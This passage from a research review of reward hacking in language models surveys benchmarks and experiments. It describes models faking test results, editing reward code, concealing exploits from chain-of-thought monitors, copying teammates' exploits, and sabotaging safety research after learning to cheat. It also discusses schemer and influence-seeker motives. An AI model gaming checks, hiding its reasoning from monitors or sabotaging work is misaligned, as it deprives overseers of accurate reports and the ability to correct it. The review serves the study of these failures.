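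The difference between V3 and R1-Zero could still have a cause other than reinforcement learning. All of their training after the initial stage differed, so V3 may have learned not to exploit from examples that R1-Zero never saw. The benchmark paper describes the comparison as observational. It also reports that within each company, the models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploit more, but those models differ in even more ways. Two Claude models never exploited on the standard tasks, although their training also included reinforcement learning.

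Helff and colleagues also surveyed finished models and concluded that only those trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers listed trains instead of finding the rule, but their results are less clear-cut. Two versions of OLMo-3 had this training and never listed trains in 1,000 puzzles. OLMo-3.1, a later version with more reinforcement learning, did so 13 times. This fits the idea that exploits grow with training, but it is only one comparison. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models.

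The controlled experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the surveys suggest. Helff and colleagues changed only the verifier, Africa and Ting changed only whether the grade counted, and both found that rewarding an exploit makes it more common. Neither tested whether reinforcement learning with a sound reward would make a model more inclined to exploit elsewhere.

### Exploits with reasons, and harder tasks

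In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of the exploits by models that show their reasoning came with an explicit justification in that reasoning, usually that the exploit was a sensible way to save time. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the code that would check its submission, saw that the code never loaded the prediction model, and submitted an empty file and made-up accuracy figures.

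A model that works out what a checker will accept before submitting anything is planning. Training may have strengthened this kind of reasoning because it had earned reward before, and if so, selection and planning both contributed. The benchmark can't show whether that happened, because the models were tested only after training. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused the behaviour, and the other 28 percent of exploits came with no stated reason.

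The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, with more data, tighter limits and hidden checks. The available exploits are the same, but the median number of commands in a successful honest solution rises from 12 to 23.

| Model | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
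| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard tasks, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive individually. A model that never uses exploits on easy tasks may do so when tasks are harder to complete honestly. Better protection of the grading files and stricter checks reduced the average exploit rate across all models from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

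### Whether more capable models exploit more

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they use exploits more often. The studies it cites disagree largely because they measure different things.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. Models were told to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 did so in 76 percent of one set of tasks, though newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The wording of the instructions could greatly affect how often a model cheated. On one set of short programming problems,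 GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent of the time when told to stop and report any faulty test. On a set of tasks from larger software projects, stricter instructions lowered its rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SpecBench*. Their agents built large programs, such as databases and compilers, with access to tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam did better on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between the visible and hidden scores as a measure of reward hacking. Reward hacking certainly explains some of the gap. One 2,900-line "compiler", for example, had memorised the test inputs. But a weak programmer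 making an honest attempt will also write features that work separately but fail when combined. Khalifa and colleagues make the same point about their own coding tests, and count a program as an exploit only with further evidence, such as answers copied from the visible tests.

The results of *ImpossibleBench* and *SpecBench* are compatible. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so greater ability can only help a model find a way to cheat. In *SpecBench*, greater ability closes the gap because a better programmer writes programs that pass both sets of tests.

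In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much models' scores on a benchmark of real bugs fell when they could no longer look up the published fixes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while the newer Opus 4.8 lost 14, falling from 87 to 73 percent. But GPT models showed no similar increase, and Composer 2.5, which started with a lower score than Opus 4.8, had the largest drop, nearly 21 points. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's suite of software tasks than any other public model the group had tested.

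The train puzzles show both effects of ability in a single experiment. The table gives results for the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Found the rule | Listed the trains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more rules and also listed more trains. GPT-5 was slightly better at finding rules than GPT-5 mini at its best, yet hardly ever listed trains. GPT-5 nano and OLMo-3 32B could barely find the rules, but one of them listed trains in three-quarters of the puzzles and the other never did. A model therefore has to be able to find the exploit before it can use it, but whether it does so depends on much more than ability, probably including how its developers trained it.

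### What would count against selection

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports what looks very much like a case in which an exploit was available, the model kept trying it and training kept rewarding it, but it didn't become more common. Selection would be a poor explanation if that happened.

Zhang trained small models on 250 short programming tasks from a widely used benchmark. Each task comes with about three tests, which accept some wrong programs. For comparison, Zhang also trained the same models with a different set of about 100 tests per task. The main experiment had five pairs of runs, each 400 steps long. In the runs with the original tests, about 15 percent of the programs that earned a reward failed the larger set. Inspection showed that nearly half of those were definitely wrong, while others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the larger set.

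The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests didn't grow. It was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference small enough to be chance. In two other model families, the share stayed flat in one and fell slightly in the other, and it did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps in either family. The weak tests did little harm to learning. On new tasks, models trained with them scored 0.2 points lower than the others, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.75 points.

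This doesn't contradict premise 3, which applies to exploits that score higher than honest work. Wrong programs that passed earned the same reward as correct ones, and the replicator equation predicts that their ratio will stay the same. Equal rewards don't always protect honest work, though. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with the digit table, copied hints earned the same reward as correct answers and still took over, but copying the hint was a single strategy that worked on every prompt. Zhang's wrong programs were more like ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The models had also produced most of the same wrong outputs before training, so there was no common trick for training to strengthen.

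Zhang's result does count against the broader claim that training will eventually increase exploitation of any flaw in a verifier. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups of responses where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the larger set of tests. The updates from those groups favoured only programs that failed the larger set, yet the share of such programs didn't grow. Zhang limits this finding to small models and short runs. In one of the two model families used for the longer runs, the experiment would probably have missed an increase of about four percentage points.

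Llama-3.1-8B in the number puzzle is a better candidate for a counterexample. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same examples as the other models, including the exploits, but its rate of cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Rewriting the test would have worked every time, so it should have earned more than honest attempts, which sometimes failed. Whether this counts against premise 3 depends on how often the model tried the exploit. An exploit with a probability of 1 percent appears in about 8 percent of groups of eight responses, so training would have had many chances to strengthen it over hundreds of steps. If it still didn't spread, the explanation based on selection would be missing something important. If the model practically never tried the exploit, there was nothing to select, and premise 2 is the one that fails. Distinguishing these cases would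 require recording how often the exploit appeared during training and what it earned compared with the other responses in its group.

In Helff and colleagues' experiment, models did not learn to list trains when listing them earned no reward from the strict verifier. If they had, something other than reward would have been spreading the exploit.

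## What happens to an exploit when the reward is changed

Helff and colleagues' strict verifier kept a model from learning to list the trains. More often, developers discover an exploit after a model has learned it, and then change the reward. If the new reward eliminates the exploit, premise 4 is false, because a stronger selection did work against it. But the exploit may persist, or a less visible variant may replace it.

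An exploit should die out if it now receives less reward than honest work and training continues. This can take a long time if the model hardly ever does anything else. Suppose a model exploits a test in 99.9 percent of its responses, and the developers repair the test so that the exploit fails and honest work passes. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight failed exploits, because their rewards are equal. Only about one group in 125 contains an honest response. The update from such a group strongly reinforces that response, and recovery speeds up as honest work becomes more common, but a short training run could end before much has changed.

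An exploit should persist if nothing selects against it. For example, if the developers drop the flawed tasks from training, the exploit is no longer rewarded, but it isn't penalised either. Training on other tasks may still strengthen or weaken the behaviour as a side effect of changing shared parameters. An exploit can also persist because the new reward scores it the same as a legitimate solution, or because training has stopped.

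A less visible variant should replace the exploit if the penalty depends on detection. Suppose an exploit earns 1.2 and honest work earns 1.0, and the developers subtract a penalty c whenever they detect the exploit. If they detect its open form 90 percent of the time and a hidden form 10 percent of the time, the two forms earn on average

1.2 − 0.9c and 1.2 − 0.1c.

With c = 0.5, the open form earns 0.75 and the hidden form 1.15. The table shows what the replicator equation predicts if nearly all exploits start open.

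| Generation | Open exploit | Hidden exploit | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 2.6% | 64% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 14% | 84% |
| 33 | Under 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 92% | 8% |

Honest work becomes more common for the first 20 generations, so the penalty seems to be working. Honest work then declines because the hidden exploit outscores it. A penalty above 2 would prevent this decline, but no penalty would if the developers never detected the hidden exploit. Ofria's organisms got past a test in much the same way. A policy gradient would spread a rare hidden exploit more slowly than the table shows.

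### Penalties on what a model writes

The reasoning that language models write before they act can openly describe an exploit. Rogero reprints an excerpt in which an OpenAI model, during training, works out that a test only checks what a program returns. It decides to return success immediately if the input is empty, and concludes, "Let's hack." A monitor, usually another language model, can read such reasoning and flag the exploit.

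*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor that could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading the agents' reasoning. When the researchers changed the reward to penalise the reasoning it flagged and trained strongly against the monitor, the agents kept exploiting and wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

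Selection could produce this result without any planning by the model. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit, which loses the reward, or by leaving the exploit out of its reasoning, which reduces the reward little or not at all. By chance, some of its responses will mention the exploit less openly than others. Responses that exploit the test without setting off the monitor score highest, so the update makes them more probable. A developer who counted only the exploits the monitor flagged would then overestimate the improvement.

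Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to prevent concealment. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), cited by Vaid, found that models can learn concealment even when the penalty applies only to their final actions, and that it carries over to tasks they have not seen. This is plausible because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the actions.

Whether an exploit is hidden depends on the check used to detect it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files to look for exploits in programming tasks. The judges were very effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. A check for edited test files would miss a program that stores the expected answers in its own code, so a penalty based on that check alone would favour storing answers over editing tests.

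Forbidding an exploit in the instructions can also change its form, even without training. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, but it also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The fall was much larger than the shift, so the instructions mostly suppressed cheating, though they also replaced some of it with another form.

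### Whether incomplete evaluation makes exploits inevitable

If every repair leaves some other gap, developers might never finish. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this problem is built into evaluation itself. They adapt a result from economics, due to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, that workers move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Their main result has four premises:

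1. Good work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the designer cares about.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.

They then assume that the agent acts as if it had its own weight for each dimension. Let w be the designer's weight for a dimension and r its weight in the evaluation. The agent's weight is λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the dimension, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't. λ, which they call the *alignment gap*, is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Since the agent gives uncovered dimensions less weight than the designer does, it puts too little effort into them. Wang and Huang call this division of effort an equilibrium because an agent with these weights has no better one.

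Suppose a designer cares equally about whether a program passes its tests, is secure and is readable, but rewards only the tests. Let w and r both be 1, let λ be 0.5, and let quality in each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights. It should spend a third on each dimension, but it spends more on the tests:

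| What the reward covers | Tests | Security | Readability | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 67% | 17% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Tests and security | 44% | 44% | 11% | 3.8% |

Adding security to the reward takes a third of the effort away from readability, even though readability is scored the same way as before. The repair therefore makes the program more secure but less readable. The program is still better overall, so this is no reason to stop making repairs.

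Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their premises, but their weakest assumption is that λ is above zero, which is not one of the numbered premises. It means that a trained agent cares less about unmeasured qualities than its designer does. They defend premise 3 by pointing out that training would be useless if agents didn't respond to evaluation. But an agent could respond to evaluation during training and still come to value the unmeasured qualities fully. λ would then be zero, and the distortion would disappear. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question that the proof can't settle.

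The loss of quality also depends on λ. When the reward covers only the tests, the loss is about 0.1 percent with λ = 0.1 and 31 percent with λ = 0.9. The theorem guarantees some loss for any λ above zero, but a loss of 0.1 percent matters little. Neglecting readability is also milder than deleting a test, and the model doesn't describe how training would reach the equilibrium. Zhang's small models did not become more likely to exploit leaky tests after hundreds of steps of training on them.

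For agents that use tools, Wang and Huang add a fifth premise, that the tools interact. If every pair of tools adds a dimension of quality, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. With five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91 to 10 percent. They conclude that the severity of reward hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools.

The conclusion about severity doesn't follow from the model. If every dimension has equal weight and λ is 0.5, the loss is 5.7 percent when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, but only 0.5 percent when it covers one of a hundred, because less effort shifts to measured work when there is so little of it. The loss would be about 80 percent if the evaluation gave that one dimension as much weight as the designer gives all hundred together. The severity therefore depends on both how much the reward leaves out and how heavily it weights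 the few things it measures.

Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a complete proof, that a capable enough agent would put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Premise 2 would then become more true as agents improved, and developers might have to strengthen their checks to keep the same coverage.

### A rewarded habit in later models

An exploit can outlast the model that learned it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly harmless example in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. According to The Deep Feed (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

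OpenAI traced the habit to a "nerdy" personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to reinforce this personality scored answers with creature metaphors higher than equivalent answers without them. By GPT-5.4, the nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of the traffic but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions relative to traffic was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the personality was involved.

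The habit spread beyond that personality through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of the examples came from earlier models and mentioned the creatures. A model trained on them picks up their metaphors too, whether or not the original reward still applies. GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins oddly often in early testing with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Khalifa and colleagues' models had learned an exploit in a similar way, from fewer than 200 bad examples.

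ChatGPT offered the nerdy personality only until March 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Withdrawing a personality stops its reward from strengthening a habit further, but training examples that already contain the habit remain. To remove the habit, developers would have to filter those examples or select against it in later training.

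The figures don't measure exactly how far the habit spread, because the mentions outside the nerdy personality include ordinary ones, such as goblins in fantasy stories. The habit was easier for OpenAI to notice because "goblin" is a rare word and easy to count. If the reward had instead favoured answers that slightly overstated how well a program worked, later models could have inherited that habit with much less chance of anyone noticing.

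### Repetition and copying without further training

Exploits can also persist, and even spread, while a model's parameters stay fixed. A language model's input often includes its own earlier actions, and sometimes those of other models, so one exploit in that input can lead to more.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word, with the answer stored in a file they could find. Each run had ten games, and the model remembered the earlier games in the run. Three models, which completed 20 runs each, exploited the file at least sometimes. They often needed several games to discover it, but once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again in later games of the same run. Two other models never used it in this set-up.

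This behaviour, which Roth and colleagues call "addictive", has simpler possible explanations. After the first exploit, the model has already found the file and can easily use it again. The runs may also have differed from the start. If the model always exploited the file in half the runs and never did in the other half, the exploit rate would be 100 percent after a first exploit and 50 percent overall, even if exploiting once had no effect on later games. A better test would show the model where the file is without letting it use the answer, then compare its later behaviour with that of a model that had used it. Whatever the cause, a model that has exploited once in a session is a poor choice for the rest of that session.

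Vaid studied how exploits pass between agents, using programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test was wrong. The agents were told not to write code specially for the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. In teams of 4 and 16, 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted exploit then exploited the test themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

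The difference between 94 and 4 percent probably exaggerates the effect of copying. Live teammates wrote these records, so accepted exploits would have appeared mostly on problems that were easy to exploit anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted exploits in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
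| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted exploit still had a large effect on all three models. The 44 percent for gpt-5.6-luna without any example seems to come from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, agents working alone whose instructions included this sentence exploited the test in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence did so in 4 of 68.

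Rejecting the exploit reduced its spread but did not stop it, so acceptance was probably not the only cause. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer judged the programs, it rejected 171 of 172 exploits, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still exploited the test. Vaid suggests that agents learn from the record how to exploit the test, as well as that doing so is allowed. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's exploit was the only example of code that passed.

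Agents can therefore still copy exploits from the record after the reward is changed, unless the developers also deal with the record. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected exploits would stop the copying, but did find that warnings helped. In networks of 256 agents with one planted exploiter and no labels, the share of agents that exploited the faulty test rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. It reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the test. Warnings worked much less well once the exploit was labelled accepted in the record, and 82 percent of agents still used the exploit.

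The effect also faded in some conditions. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted exploit used one again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents used an exploit on the second problem. An exploit that persists only through a model's input can disappear when that input is removed, which is much easier than retraining the model.

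Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the exploit, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted exploit. But the difference between companies varies with the models compared. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied exploits far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Newer models that cheat less

The best evidence that exploits can become rarer across a wide range of tasks comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates among the 20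 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This ranking doesn't track change over time, but it includes some older models from the same companies. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 4.1 percent, less than a third of Claude Opus 5's 14.1 percent. The 4.1 percent is uncertain, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but even the top of that range is well below the older model's rate. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

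*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, shows the same trend in an earlier comparison. On coding problems with no honest solution, Mythos Preview used exploits in 37.5 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 45.0 percent. When the instructions discouraged exploits, the rates fell to 20.0 and 37.5 percent, so the instructions had a larger effect on Mythos Preview, the newer model.

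Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In Kouremetis's study, also from July, 37.1 percent of passes under the basic instructions involved cheating, and only one of the 22 models never cheated. These studies predate the November releases at the top of Gray Swan's ranking, so they don't contradict a recent decline, but they show how much the rate depends on the task. Roth and colleagues found that most models exploited games more often as the games got harder, so a rate of 0.8 percent on ordinary tasks may not hold on very difficult ones.

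How the developers achieved the low rates is less clear. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers have described efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking while training models on coding tasks, and to reduce it in released models. Such efforts would make exploits earn less reward than honest work, which is the condition for them to die out. But Gray Swan's scores measure only behaviour, not its cause. Better models may also cheat less because they can complete more tasks honestly, in which case they may still use the exploit on tasks they can't complete.

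Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, so the newer models probably learned something more general than avoiding these particular loopholes. A low score could also mean that less visible exploits have replaced the ones Gray Swan can detect. Vaid's experiment is some evidence against this for Claude Opus 5.5, because the model reported the faulty test every time. To exploit the test covertly, it would have had to pass it and not mention the fault.

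## Whether exploiting a reward turns into wider misbehaviour

Premise 6 is that lasting exploits turn into wider misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage. We can't tell from the exploit alone whether this will happen, because several mechanisms inside a model could produce the same exploit.

Suppose a model learns to pass coding tests by making its program exit before the tests run. Training may have given it:

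- a narrow habit of adding the exit command when it sees tests of this kind
- a general tendency to look for gaps in whatever check it faces
- a goal of being rewarded, so that it works out what the grader will accept and does that
- some other goal, such as staying in use, which a high score helps it to achieve

If all four would lead to the same actions in training, they are tied for reward, but they differ in what the model is likely to do elsewhere:

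| What the model learned | New task with a different loophole | Open offer of high reward for doing harm | Task that nobody scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | Misses the loophole | Ignores the offer | Acts as it did in training |
| Tendency to exploit | Looks for the loophole | May accept | May still take shortcuts |
| Goal of being rewarded | Uses the loophole if it expects a reward | Accepts | Unclear, but may act as if someone were scoring it |
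| Another goal | Uses the loophole if that helps | Refuses if accepting would get it withdrawn | Pursues its goal |

### Whether training makes reward a goal

Alexander Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training a model on reward doesn't by itself give the model the goal of being rewarded. Like Ringer, Turner starts from the update, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A robot that earns reward for picking up litter might therefore learn a rule that doesn't mention reward, such as "if there is litter in the middle of the picture, reach for it". A large collection of such rules, each active in its own circumstances, could earn a high reward even if the robot had no concept of reward.

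Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. A planner that picks the future with the most predicted reward does aim at reward, because its designers built it to. Turner also accepted that a model could come to value reward, but argued against assuming that it would.

Turner's argument covers most reinforcement learning on language models. But a language model can reason about a grader before it answers, and a training update can strengthen that reasoning too. The argument therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking language models, and only experiments can show whether training produces them.

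### Motives that get themselves selected

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the idea of selection to motives inside a model. A motive gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. They compare motives by tracing the effects of each one's actions through a causal diagram. For a coding agent, passing tests and getting a high score from a scoring model both raise the reward, and a higher reward gives the motive behind those actions more influence over the model that the developers eventually deploy.

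Suppose a model's motive is to raise the reward recorded in a log file. Passing tests raises both the recorded reward and the reward used in training, so training strengthens the motive. If the model instead finds a way to edit the log file without changing the reward used in training, the recorded reward rises but training doesn't strengthen the motive. Whether selection favours this motive therefore depends on what the model can do.

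In their simplified diagram, three kinds of motive do best:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives that together earn a high reward across the training tasks.

If the reward is flawed, a model with the motive its developers intended gets less reward than a model with one of these other motives. For example, a model motivated to pass only correct tests loses reward wherever a test is wrong.

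Mallen and Shlegeris accept that training might produce a kludge, such as Turner's collection of rules, but they give a reason to expect more general motives. Suppose training includes 100 equally common kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A habit that fits one kind can earn credit in 1 percent of tasks, while a motive that works everywhere can earn credit in all of them. The general motive also helps with new tasks for which the model has no habit yet. This advantage shrinks if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because a few habits would then be enough.

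It is harder to say whether a general motive would be a schemer's or a fitness-seeker's. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, which might make schemers more likely. One reader objected that we can't infer anything from the number of goals unless we know how likely a neural network is to learn each one. A schemer also has to reason from its goal to the need for a high score, a step that a fitness-seeker can skip. If this extra reasoning never affects what the model does in training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

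Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to find the motive that would earn the most reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some exploits that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. An early penalty might also deter a model from an exploit for the rest of training, even if a subtler version would have earned reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, adds that the theory leaves out how AI systems might change their motives by reflecting on them or by sharing memories. These processes may matter more than training.

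Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* looks more closely at one of the three groups. A model might want a high reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. It might instead want a high *return* for its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, every action has the same return, and the two motives lead to the same behaviour, so training can't distinguish them. The difference could matter later, because a model that cares only about its current action would be less able to carry out a long plan against its developers.

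A third possibility is an influence-seeker, a model whose goal is to be deployed, even if that means getting less reward. Redwood Research compares it with a reward-seeker in an "honest test", where developers truthfully offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, even though this reveals its motive, while an influence-seeker should refuse because accepting would get it withdrawn. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

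The two essays share an author, but the second is less reassuring. The first describes fitness-seekers as relatively controllable, since they are likely to keep doing whatever developers reward. The second warns that this reassurance depends on developers noticing the fitness-seekers. Training away the reward-seekers that developers can see may select for influence-seekers or schemers that they can't see, much as penalties for visible exploits can favour hidden ones. Both essays reason about idealised motives, and Redwood Research expects real models to have a mixture of them.

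### From flattery to reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024) was an early test of whether small exploits lead to larger ones. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. The model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views in an early task, and by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished in a later one. The researchers then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

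The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of these it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts, though it would have done so about 137 times at the first model's rate. The exploiting behaviour had therefore spread from one kind of task to another, which a habit limited to the original tasks wouldn't explain.

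The researchers then retrained the model not to exploit the early tasks, which made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the original series didn't prevent tampering either.

The experiment shows that this spread is possible, but it occurred at a rate of about 0.14 percent and under favourable conditions. The researchers had arranged the tasks in graduated steps and given the model access to the reward code. Tampering is also still a way to get reward, so the result is stronger evidence for a general tendency to exploit than for premise 6.

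### Sabotage after exploits in coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported stronger evidence in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They chose coding tasks from the company's real training because a model could cheat on them. For example, it could exit before the tests ran, or return an object that tested as equal to any answer. The researchers told the model about the exploits, either in its instructions or by first training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning.

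When the model learned to exploit the tests, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear safe. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to misbehaviour in unrelated situations.

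Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent in more complex tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in models that learned from examples. After training on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when told to format its answer as Python code. Tests that look nothing like the original training can therefore miss most of the misalignment.

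### Whether the misbehaviour depends on supplied knowledge

One objection to the Anthropic experiment is that the researchers supplied the exploits. They reportedly had great difficulty getting the model to find exploits by itself. A model may also learn to associate reward hacking with bad character from documents that describe it, in which case the documents partly caused the misbehaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to use the exploits when the instructions described them, even though the instructions also asked the models not to use them. Only the two Olmo models, and not the two GPT-OSS models, learned to use the exploits when they knew about them only from invented documents.

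Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the exploits. In the runs with documents, the Olmo models misbehaved in 5.7 to 12.8 percent of cases, averaged over six tests. One test accounted for most of this misbehaviour. In it, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules, and the worst model did so 65 percent of the time. The documents also raised misbehaviour in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models, so part of the effect can come from the documents.

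In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks that had loopholes, without telling the models about them. Both models found exploits fairly easily. One exploit replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting a task, but Kimi never announced that it would cheat.

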